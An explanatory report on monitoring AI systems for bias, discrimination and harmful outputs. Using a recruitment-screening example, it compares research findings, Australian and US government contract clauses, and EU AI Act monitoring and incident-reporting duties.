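# Monitoring AI for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs in client services

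## What has to be monitored, and who is responsible

Monitoring an AI system means measuring how it behaves once people use it for real work. Firms that use AI on behalf of clients watch mainly for results that differ between groups of people, such as men and women, and for outputs that could hurt, mislead or demean someone. The practice is still new. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It found wide agreement that systems in use need monitoring but few settled methods for doing it.

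### The parties

An insurer might hire a recruitment firm to fill fifty call-centre jobs. The firm might buy a screening model from a software company and put a chatbot on the application page to answer candidates' questions about pay, hours and deadlines.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes how such screening works in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). A candidate sends in a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's software searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. A candidate who scores below a set threshold may be rejected before any human recruiter has seen the application.

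The software company is the developer, which builds the model. The recruitment firm is the service provider, a firm that uses or supplies AI while working for a client. The client here is the insurer. The candidate is the affected person, someone the output concerns or reaches, who usually didn't choose or pay for the system. At a bank the affected person would be a borrower, and at a hospital, a patient.

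Under the EU's AI Act, the developer is the "provider" and an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work is a "deployer". Here the deployer could be the recruitment firm, the insurer or both. A deployer that substantially modifies a general-purpose model may also take on a provider's duties, as Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*.

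Real supply chains often have more links than this. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) puts the number of commercial AI tools for human resources at over 250. It describes screening systems in which one vendor's software extracts the facts from a CV, another vendor's ranks the candidates, and the employer sets the cut-off.

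### Bias, discrimination and harmful output

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. In the United States, separate federal statutes cover race, sex, disability and age in employment.

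Bias is any systematic difference in how a system treats or describes groups, lawful or not. If the screening model scores men's CVs two points above women's on average, it is biased, whatever the reason for the gap. (The ICO splits the words differently in *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, where bias is a trait of decision-making and discrimination is the adverse effect that follows from it.)

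Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, if a model gives a CV a lower score when only the name changes from Ryan to Emily, the score depends on the candidate's apparent sex. Under section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010*, an employer can defend such treatment as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim only if the characteristic is age.

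Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in US law, arises from a rule that applies to everybody. Under section 19 of the same Act, the rule is discriminatory if it puts people who share a characteristic, including the person complaining, at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. US employers have a similar defence, but must show that the procedure is job-related and a business necessity.

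In the running case, the model might mark down anyone who has worked part-time. If more women than men in the sector work part-time, women lose more points, even though the model has no field for sex. The ICO uses a similar example, working hours in redundancy decisions, to explain why deleting the sex column does not remove the problem. Working hours act as a proxy, information that stands in for the missing characteristic.

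Harmful output is AI output that can injure, mislead, demean or endanger someone, whether or not a protected group is involved. The recruitment firm's chatbot might mock a candidate's spelling or reveal another candidate's home address. Raman and colleagues include privacy violations, disinformation and toxic content among the harms of general-purpose models, in addition to biased portrayals of groups.

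"Bias" can also mean political slant rather than unequal treatment, and readers of US federal documents can confuse the two. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Its two "Unbiased AI Principles" are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and one of its suggested tests compares a model's answers to pairs of politically oriented prompts. A letter from the Department of Energy (2026) repeats both principles. A chatbot could answer every political question even-handedly and still quote women lower salaries. So if a vendor assures the insurer that its model meets the federal principles, the insurer still doesn't know whether the model discriminates.

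### How these problems come apart

A gap between groups may be lawful. The ICO describes a bank whose credit model gives women lower scores. This puts women at a disadvantage and so appears discriminatory, but the bank may be within equality law if it can show that using the model is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Similarly, if the insurer's call centre serves Welsh-speaking customers, requiring Welsh will shut out most candidates who grew up abroad, but it may still be justified if the job really needs it. Monitoring can find the gap, but deciding whether the job justifies it requires a legal judgement.

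Harm can affect everyone equally. If the chatbot gives every candidate the same wrong closing date, some will miss the chance to apply, and comparing results for men and women will not reveal the error.

Discrimination is easiest to miss when no single output looks wrong. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five language models, mostly older ones, then estimated a salary for each version in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as the recruiter, the average gap was $899. For a single résumé, though, the difference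 could go either way, and an estimate that is $899 lower doesn't look offensive or implausible. Somebody reading the outputs one at a time would probably pass them all.

Part of that gap came from wording. The male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones adjectives such as "empathetic", in line with how people often describe men and women. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés the same adjectives and phrases, the name, title and pronoun alone still raised the male estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one of four in the senior expert's. Legally, a lower estimate because of "Mrs" looks like direct discrimination, while a lower estimate for anyone who writes "empathetic" is closer to a neutral rule that disadvantages women more.

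Equal results can hide unequal treatment too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out in the totals. The recruitment firm's model might give women extra credit for customer-service experience and penalise them, but not men, for a career break. Half the shortlist could be women, but a woman with a career break and no customer-service experience would still lose points that a man with the same record would keep.

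### Why one test before launch is not enough

The recruitment firm can and should test for all of this before the first candidate applies. But such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, as Rao and colleagues point out, and the same input can produce different outputs at different times. What the firm tested also changes after launch, which engineers call drift.

A screening system's outcomes for different groups can change even when the software doesn't, because they depend on who applies as well as on how the model scores them. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a system that treats groups acceptably at 1,000 applications a month but produces a disparate impact at 10,000, during a hiring surge. Lay-offs elsewhere in an industry and the end of the university year also change the mix of candidates.

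The recruitment firm's test result from last year does not carry over to a new version of the model, because a new version can shrink a gap, remove it or reverse it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave fourteen language models pairs of invented candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, 24,024 pairs per model, and asked whether to call each candidate for a phone screen. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended calling candidates with White-sounding names more often, by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. Between two of Meta's Llama models released four months apart, a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names shrank to almost nothing, although the second model was also much larger. These results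 are enough to show that gaps can change between versions, but the study has only one model from 2023, so it gives little support for a general claim about older models.

A test result does not carry over from one task to another either. Gao and colleagues found no model from 2024 or later that significantly favoured men at the phone-screen stage, while Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men in every model they tried, including GPT-4o-mini. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies had different designs and only the names varied in the phone-screen study. But a firm that tested its model for shortlisting and then let staff use it to suggest starting pay would be relying on a test that did not cover pay.

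Staff drift into uses that nobody planned. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* distinguishes software that makes a decision without meaningful human involvement from software that only supports a human who decides. Its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, drew on evidence from more than 30 employers and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Many of them do not realise this, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026). The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not reliably show how common this is among employers in general.

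The recruitment firm plans for a recruiter to read every application with the score as a guide, but in a busy week the recruiter reads only the forty with the highest scores. The score alone then decides the outcome for everyone else, so a trial of recruiter and software working together no longer reflects what the firm does. Some uses are even harder to notice. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues ran mentioned employees who put work questions to AI services through personal accounts.

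### Who can see what

Each party in the running case holds part of the evidence.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (software company) | Training data, the model's workings, its own test results, the timing of updates | How each customer sets up and uses the model; what happens to the candidates |
| Service provider (recruitment firm) | Applications, scores, cut-offs, chatbot conversations | Training data and the model's workings; often, who finally got the job |
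| Client (insurer) | Interviews, offers, pay, later performance | Candidates whom the software rejected early; how it scored them |
| Affected person (candidate) | Their own application, conversation and result | The scoring method; how other candidates fared |

The further an organization is from a model's developer, the less information it has about the model. The OMB memo warns agencies to expect this when they buy through resellers and other intermediaries. The developer, in turn, learns how customers use its model only if they tell it or it monitors them. Even answering a simple question, such as whether women who apply to the insurer are less likely than men to be hired, requires the recruitment firm's record of rejections, the insurer's record of offers, and data on applicants' sex, which both may lack.

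Candidates are the least able to detect bias. According to the ICO, UK data protection law lets them find out that an employer is using automated decisions, ask how it reached a decision made without human involvement, contest that decision and have a person review it. Using these rights may correct one mistake but cannot reveal a pattern, because one result gives almost no evidence about an average gap of 2%.

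The causes of unfair results are also hard to trace when knowledge is split between firms. Suppose the software that extracts facts from CVs often misreads foreign date formats and leaves the years of experience blank. The ranking software treats a blank as zero, and the insurer's cut-off is three years. Each vendor can defend its own part, but together the parts reject people who built their careers abroad. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that in such systems no single actor could see enough to audit the whole, even with full cooperation. That is probably too pessimistic, because the audit they propose tests the components both separately and together, and cooperating firms could arrange one. Their paper reviews literature and regulation and does not measure how often working systems fail in this way. Without cooperation, auditing the whole system is clearly difficult, and Raman and colleagues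 expect developers and deployers to blame one another when outsiders cannot see who supplied what to whom.

The party responsible for a model's results is not necessarily the one that understands or controls it. Sharma and Molamohammadi read US employment law as assuming that an employer runs its entire hiring process. On that reading, the insurer can be liable for the results of a model it cannot inspect. The recruitment firm can change a cut-off or switch the chatbot off, but it cannot retrain the model. The developer can retrain it, but may have no duty to do so at the insurer's request unless a contract requires it.

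## What contracts require of service providers

A client that cannot inspect or retrain a model can still require its supplier by contract to test the model, report problems and fix them. Most of these contracts are private, but governments publish their standard terms, and two sets of those terms deal with bias. One is a contract template from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency. The other is a clause that the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, brought into force in October 2026.

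### Australia's template

Australian agencies can take the template from BuyICT, the government's marketplace for technology. It covers AI systems that run as a cloud service, and it offers two alternative sets of AI clauses. Clauses 38 to 42 are for a ready-made product that the client configures itself. Clauses 44 to 50 are for a system that the service provider builds to order, or installs and configures for the client. The client keeps one set and deletes the other. (In the contract's own wording, the client is the "Buyer" and the service provider the "Seller".)

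If the insurer bought its screening system from the recruitment firm on the ready-made terms, clause 40.2.3 would require the firm's testing and monitoring to find any output that may lead to different treatment of a person because of a protected characteristic, may result in bias, or may harm someone. A score that drops when the name changes from Ryan to Emily is different treatment, a penalty for part-time work is bias, and a chatbot that reveals a home address does harm. Because the clause covers outputs that "may" have these results, the firm would have to identify them without waiting for proof that they do.

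The clause does not set which groups to compare, how big a gap counts or how often to check. The firm must follow an AI Technical Standard, "best industry practice" and whatever the client writes into its specification. Since Rao and colleagues found few settled methods for monitoring systems in use, "best practice" gives the firm a lot of discretion over how it monitors. If the specification has nothing on bias, the insurer would struggle to prove that the firm had monitored badly.

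Two exclusions narrow the duty further. The firm does not have to monitor or test outputs "solely based on" the client's own inputs and configurations, and it is not responsible to the extent that the client causes or contributes to the breach. The exclusion for configurations is reasonable. If the insurer sets a cut-off of three years' experience that shuts out people who built their careers abroad, the insurer is better placed than the firm to notice.

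The part about inputs is harder to apply, because every CV the insurer uploads is arguably the insurer's input. Read broadly, the exclusion removes nearly all live use from the duty and leaves only laboratory testing. A narrow reading makes the exclusion cover almost nothing, because the model always contributes something to a score, so no score depends "solely" on a CV. A client that wants live monitoring should amend the clause so that candidates' applications don't count as its own inputs.

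Clause 38.5, headed "Fairness", requires the service provider to ensure that the system "does not discriminate, or cause or facilitate discrimination" on any ground in the anti-discrimination laws that the contract lists, and that it "does not cause harm to any person". The client can add optional promises, for example that the system won't perpetuate stereotypes or undermine public confidence in the government.

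The contract then excuses breaches that the client causes, but this provision refers to clause 44.6.1, which is in the alternative set. A client that follows the drafting instructions deletes that set, so the provision then refers to a clause that no longer exists. This looks like a mistake, and service providers should correct it before they sign.

Clause 38.3 requires the firm to notify the client immediately, and follow the client's reasonable directions, if the firm knows or suspects that an AI incident has occurred or that an AI hazard exists. In common usage, an incident is harm that has happened and a hazard is harm that could happen. A salary estimate that averages 2% lower for women is harder to recognise as an incident than a chatbot that insults a candidate. To cover such cases, the client can use an optional trigger that requires notice whenever circumstances listed in the specification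 occur, which could include any month in which women's interview rate falls below 80% of men's.

Clause 38.4 requires a circuit breaker, a control that stops the system at once. The client must be able to trigger it both directly and by instructing the service provider. The service provider must also stop the system when it learns of an incident or a hazard. This duty is severe if taken literally, because the recruitment firm would have to switch off its chatbot on learning that it *could* mock someone's spelling, even if it never had.

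The client may also have rights to audit the service provider or terminate the contract. Clause 34 does not affect those rights or any remedies under the applicable law.

The service provider must keep automatic logs of the system's decisions and outputs and give the client access to them throughout the contract period. But a rejected candidate may complain after the contract has ended, so a client that screens people should use the optional clause on document retention, which lets it set its own rules for keeping records.

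The service provider may use only a model that the specification names or the client approves, and it must ask the client before any change that takes the model outside the agreed requirements. The template lists three such requirements: country of origin, ownership and the location of data. An ordinary update from the same developer would change none of them. Gao and colleagues found that gaps between groups can shrink or reverse from one version to the next, so the client should name the exact version in the specification.

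### When the service provider also configures the system

The clauses for built or configured systems place more duties on the service provider because it controls more of the result. It must supply, on request or with every output, the information the client needs to understand the logic behind an individual output and which features contributed to it. This duty is optional for ready-made products. The drafting notes suggest that the client also ask which changes to the inputs would have produced a different output. For a rejected candidate, the change might be two more years of experience, or it might be a different first name, which would suggest bias.

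The service provider must also warn the client's staff about the tendency to rely too heavily on AI outputs, as when a busy recruiter reads only the highest-scoring applications. Another option requires the system to be transparent enough for affected people to understand how it reached a decision.

The notice duty also has a stricter trigger. For ready-made products, it begins when the service provider knows of or suspects an incident, but here it begins when an incident occurs. In practice, the service provider therefore bears the risk of failing to detect an incident.

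These clauses are less strict in one respect. The service provider's duty to stop the system is optional, and it has an exception. If stopping would cause irreversible harm beyond the harm of continuing, the service provider must contact the client at once to agree what to do. That makes sense for a system that helps dispatch ambulances. Oddly, the ready-made terms have no such exception, though a hospital can depend on a ready-made product too.

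The fairness promise is nearly identical in both sets, but in this one the excuse for breaches the client causes is optional, and the client can strike it out.

### The American clause

GSA released two public drafts of its clause 552.239-7001 in 2026, one in March and one in June. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency then issued a final text as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its own purchasing regulation before completing formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. In late November it was still a class deviation awaiting formal rulemaking, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

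GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contains the full March text. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that text with the June draft. The provisions on bias changed as follows.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of performance | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the Unbiased AI Principles | "Ensure" that it does | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
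| Notice of a change that materially increases output bias | Seven days from identifying the change | Seven days, or as soon as practicable after an unplanned change or a security emergency | Seven days |
| Government tests | At any time; the government may keep its benchmarks secret | At any time; the government must reveal its benchmarks if it penalises a contractor for biased AI | Right to run automated tests remains |
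| Suspension | Until the contractor deals with the problem | Until the contractor deals with the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

The one-word change in June made the contractor's obligation much stricter. A contractor that promises "commercial efforts" can defend itself by showing that it did what firms in its trade normally do. Pullin and colleagues point out that if it promises to "ensure" the result, it cannot excuse a failure by citing the model supplier's commercial practices. The final text returned to a promise of effort.

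#### Which bias?

The Unbiased AI Principles do not cover unequal treatment of groups. The seven-day notice may be wider, since it covers any material increase in "output bias". But the March draft's duty to document "known biases" gives as examples commercial, political and personal considerations, advertising, endorsements and corrupt interests, none of which concerns unequal treatment of men and women or of ethnic groups.

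In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a related complaint about the final text. She supports testing models for bias but objected that the same sentence lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she found unclear. An agency that uses a model to screen job applicants or benefit claims should therefore state in its order that "bias" includes unequal results between protected groups.

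#### When the seven days begin

Under the March draft, the contractor's seven days to give notice ran from "identifying" a change that materially increases bias. A contractor that doesn't test for bias after an update will identify no such change, so the seven days never begin. The notice duty therefore depends on a testing duty, but the draft's testing duty only required the contractor to evaluate outputs regularly against verified factual sources, which would catch a wrong closing date for applications but not a pay gap.

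That evaluation also had to exclude "Data Outputs", the material that the system generates for the government under the contract. Another provision barred people from reviewing government data unless the service or an incident strictly required it. These provisions sensibly protect confidential data, but they limit the contractor to looking for bias in its own test material, so only the agency can look for it in the real results. A client that insists on the same confidentiality must monitor the live results itself or allow the service provider to do it.

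The March draft required the contractor's notice to describe the change and its purpose, the method the contractor used to evaluate the change, and any new limitations or trade-offs. The evaluation method is the most useful of these because it shows the client whether anyone compared groups.

The final clause adds a separate 72-hour deadline for contractors to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Both deadlines can apply if a change increases bias and also breaches the contract.

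#### Tests that the client runs

The government has a right to run its own tests, so it doesn't have to rely on the contractor's candour. The March draft required the contractor to provide tools for running the government's benchmarks automatically on the live system, configured as government staff use it. This matters because a developer's published test results describe a model without the client's instructions, documents and settings.

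If the government keeps its benchmarks secret, contractors can't tune their models to the questions. But they also can't check whether the test is any good, and could lose a contract because of a poor one. The June draft struck a reasonable balance by letting the government test in secret but requiring it to reveal its benchmarks when it took action against a contractor over biased AI.

The March draft also required the contractor to make reasonable efforts to let the government try a successor model alongside the old one before withdrawing the old one. The minimum was 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. While both versions are available, a client can run the same few hundred matched CVs through each and see whether the gap between groups has changed. Once the old version is withdrawn, the client can only compare the new results with any it recorded earlier.

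### What the industry objected to

Critics objected strongly to the March draft's scope, its ban on foreign AI components, the broad licence it gave the government and the informal process GSA was using to make the rule. One provision would have barred the system from refusing a request on the basis of the contractor's or developer's own discretionary policies, which are the source of many safeguards against harmful content. A contract could thus have required a contractor to report weaker safeguards while forbidding it to apply some of them. GSA removed the provision in June and softened the ban on foreign components. It also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes.

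The June draft drew more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the objectors, and the Unbiased AI Principles among the things they objected to. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the duties that would pass down to developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer may never know that a federal contractor is using it, let alone sign a contract about it.

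GSA then cut the principles from most of the clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". An executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles, and contractors must still hand over related documents and test methods on request. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the final wording left less room for political pressure on suppliers but still left some.

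GSA also narrowed the clause's scope, with a large effect on service providers. Pullin and colleagues warned that the June draft might have covered a consultancy that ran government data through a chatbot to prepare a report, even though it sold no AI. The final clause applies when the government buys AI, and generally not when a contractor uses AI internally. So a recruitment firm that ranked an agency's applicants with its own language model, and delivered only a shortlist, would probably fall outside the clause unless the contracting officer decided otherwise. A scoring model that isn't a language model would also fall outside it. The contractors' request for this change was reasonable, since few want federal rules to govern every tool they use. But it makes no difference to people who are rejected whether the agency or its contractor owns the software.

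The Australian template has a similar limit. Clause 35 bans certain products, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, anywhere in the service's supply chain, but the fairness and monitoring duties apply only to the AI system that the service provider supplies. A client that buys a service rather than a system needs to extend those duties to the tools that its provider uses to deliver the service.

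### Promising a result or promising an effort

"Does not discriminate" is an attractive promise to a client. If a candidate wins a claim against the insurer, the insurer can seek compensation from the recruitment firm without proving that the firm was careless. The promise also gives the firm a financial reason to choose its model well.

A promise not to discriminate has serious faults as a monitoring tool. The service provider may be breaking it on the day it signs. Every model that Keita and colleagues tested favoured men in its salary estimates. If a firm promised no discrimination but used one of those models to suggest starting pay, it would be relying on its client not to check the estimates for bias.

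Whether the firm has kept the promise may also depend on facts that only the client knows. For example, a requirement to speak Welsh may be justified at one call centre but not at another. The recruitment firm cannot promise that the requirements are lawful for a job it doesn't manage. The excuse for breaches that the client causes partly solves this problem, but the parties may then dispute who caused a breach.

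The most serious fault of an absolute promise is that it discourages the service provider from checking its own system. If a firm promises perfection and then measures a shortfall, it has produced evidence against itself. Under the Australian template terms, it may also have to notify the client immediately and switch the system off. A firm that never measures may never find anything to report. The template counters this with a separate duty to monitor, and any client that asks for an absolute promise should include one too.

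A promise to follow a process avoids these faults because the service provider can keep it and the client can check that it has. For example, the firm might promise to compare interview rates every month and send the insurer the figures. But the firm would still keep this promise if it reported each month that women reach interview at 70% of men's rate and did nothing else. The Australian duty to mitigate bias in training data "to the extent reasonably possible" has the same weakness, since a large bias may remain after every reasonable step.

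GSA's move from "commercial efforts" to "ensure" and back to "reasonable efforts" suggests that large suppliers will resist making an absolute promise even when a very large customer asks for one. The evidence is limited because the objections were partly to the vagueness and politics of the principles, whereas a promise not to discriminate refers to an established body of law. Still, a small client is unlikely to get an absolute promise from a major developer when the US government gave up asking for one.

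A client should ask for both a promise of result, to settle who pays, and a promise of process, to find problems while people can still be helped. If the client can get only one, the promise of process is usually worth more to the people the system judges, provided that somebody must act on a bad result.

### Terms that a private client can check

Zava recommends that private clients copy the structure of GSA's clause, which combines notice of a model change with access to the replacement and tests that the buyer runs, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. The aim is to tie each promised right to something the buyer can test. If the insurer is only notified that the developer will retire a model in 60days, it knows when the change will happen but not whether the replacement treats candidates differently.

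A workable clause on ongoing results needs a named metric, a threshold, a data source, a frequency and a consequence. The terms below would suit the insurer and the recruitment firm. The numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how many people apply and what is at stake.

| Element | Possible term | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Impact ratio at the interview stage: each group's interview rate divided by that of the most favoured group | Each side picks the measure that suits it |
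| Threshold | Below 0.80, with at least 100 applicants in each group | The parties argue over whether a gap is "material" |
| Data source | The firm's log of every application, score and rejection, with the insurer's record of interviews | The firm counts only the candidates it put forward |
| Frequency | Monthly, and before any new model version goes live | One good result at launch has to last for years |
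| Consequence | Notice within two working days, human review of rejections meanwhile, a cure plan (a written plan for putting the problem right) within ten working days, and a right to terminate if the next two monthly results also fail | The firm reports the gap and carries on |

If 300 women and 300 men apply in a month, and 90 women and 120 men reach interview, the rates are 30% and 40%, the ratio is 0.75, and the firm has two working days to tell the insurer. If only ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men reach interview, the ratio is also 0.75, but interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. The clause sets a minimum number of applicants so that the firm isn't penalized for chance differences in very small groups.

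Crossing the threshold should trigger an investigation but not count as a breach in itself. The gap may have a lawful explanation, and a firm that loses money whenever it reports a bad figure will look for a measurement method that gives better ones. The firm should be in breach if it fails to measure, report or act. The contract also needs a clause for harmful outputs that affect every group alike. The parties could agree that a person will read a sample of conversations each week, that a short list of outputs will require immediate notice, and that the insurer can suspend the system without asking permission.

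Judged against these five elements, both government texts are strong on consequences but weak on measurement. An Australian client can order the system stopped, and a US agency can suspend it at any time, but neither text's standard wording sets a numerical threshold for a gap between groups. The Australian template has a place for one in the specification. GSA's clause uses only the word "materially" as its threshold and lets the government choose which benchmarks to run.

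The recruitment firm can keep these promises only if its own supplier has made matching ones. GSA handles this through "flowdown" terms, which a contractor must copy into its subcontracts. Under the final clause, these terms bind subcontractors that handle government data and do AI work on the system, and the main contractor must use best efforts to vet the subcontractors it chooses. Private contracts include such terms only if the parties think to add them. If the insurer is entitled to test each new version before it goes live, the firm can honor that right only if the software company supplies the version in advance and keeps the old one running in the meantime.

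## Laws and professional rules that require monitoring

Anti-discrimination law mostly concerns results, so a firm that never checks its screening model breaks that law only if the model discriminates. A smaller group of laws requires monitoring. The broadest of these, the EU's AI Act, does not yet apply to hiring tools. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 but later replaced it with one that does not require bias testing. New York City has enforced a requirement for annual bias audits since 2023, though few employers seem to publish them. Insurers, hospitals, financial firms and lawyers also have their own rules.

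### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam marking as examples. A chatbot that only tells job candidates about pay and closing dates would normally fall outside this category, but it would probably count as high-risk if it also scored their answers.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for hiring, credit and the other uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system on the market before December 2027 stays exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August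 2030. The insurer could therefore still be using an exempt screening model in 2029. A developer that rebuilds its model every few months will find it harder to rely on the exemption.

#### What the developer must look for

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires the developer to examine its training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The developer must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom deployers will use the system.

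Article 10 specifically addresses systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. Suppose the screening model learns each year from the people the insurer hired the year before. If it ranked women low last year, the insurer will have hired few women, and this year's data will seem to confirm that women make poor candidates.

The article sets no numerical threshold or timetable. It mainly covers data, and balanced data do not guarantee equal scores. If a system doesn't learn from data, such as a set of hand-written scoring rules, the developer has to check only the data used for testing.

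The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to detect bias, but Orrick points out that the wider permission creates no such duty.

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, after launch the developer must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. It must use these data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on data. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This analysis should cover cases where a ranking model treats a blank left by another vendor's software as zero years of experience.

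Article 72 says only that deployers "may" supply data, so a developer that needs candidates' results should make its customers promise them by contract.

The developer must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the plan, so a developer that waits for the template may have only three months to set up monitoring based on it.

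#### What the deployer must do

The recruitment firm and the insurer are likely to be deployers if both use the screening model in their own work. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out their duties, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, has the same wording. Deployers must:

- monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use";
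- assign competent, trained people with the authority to oversee it;
- make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them;
- tell the developer or distributor and the regulator, without undue delay, and suspend the system if they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when they follow the instructions;
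- tell the developer immediately about a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

The developer writes the instructions, so it largely decides what the deployer has to watch. If the instructions don't cover comparing men's and women's results, the insurer could argue that it doesn't have to compare them. That would be risky, because without the comparison the insurer couldn't tell when it has to suspend the system.

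If EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, complying with those governance rules counts as monitoring the AI system under Article 26. The insurer may well qualify, and the article doesn't limit this provision to financial decisions. The insurer could then avoid the Act's specific monitoring duty for its hiring model, even though governance rules for insurers weren't designed with job applicants in mind.

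A service provider can also take on the developer's duties for a system it did not build. Under Article 25, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, a firm becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A recruitment firm that sells the screening model under its own brand would have to satisfy Articles 10, 72 and 73. A firm that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs probably would too.

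The original developer must then help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A recruitment firm should look for that statement in the developer's terms before it starts ranking candidates.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess an AI system's likely effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must name the groups at risk, send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when the facts change. The insurer would need an assessment for an AI system that prices life cover, but not for one it uses to screen its own job applicants.

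#### When discrimination is a serious incident

Developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, in the country where the incident happened. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The developer can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report.

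One kind of serious incident is an infringement of EU-law obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". Read literally, that could include a single unlawful rejection. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is narrower and says firms should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action.

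The draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, and a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects people from mainly minority neighbourhoods. Discrimination through a proxy can therefore count. The duty still applies when a human makes the final decision. If the software discards qualified women and the employer considers only the remaining candidates, the draft treats the software as an indirect cause of the harm.

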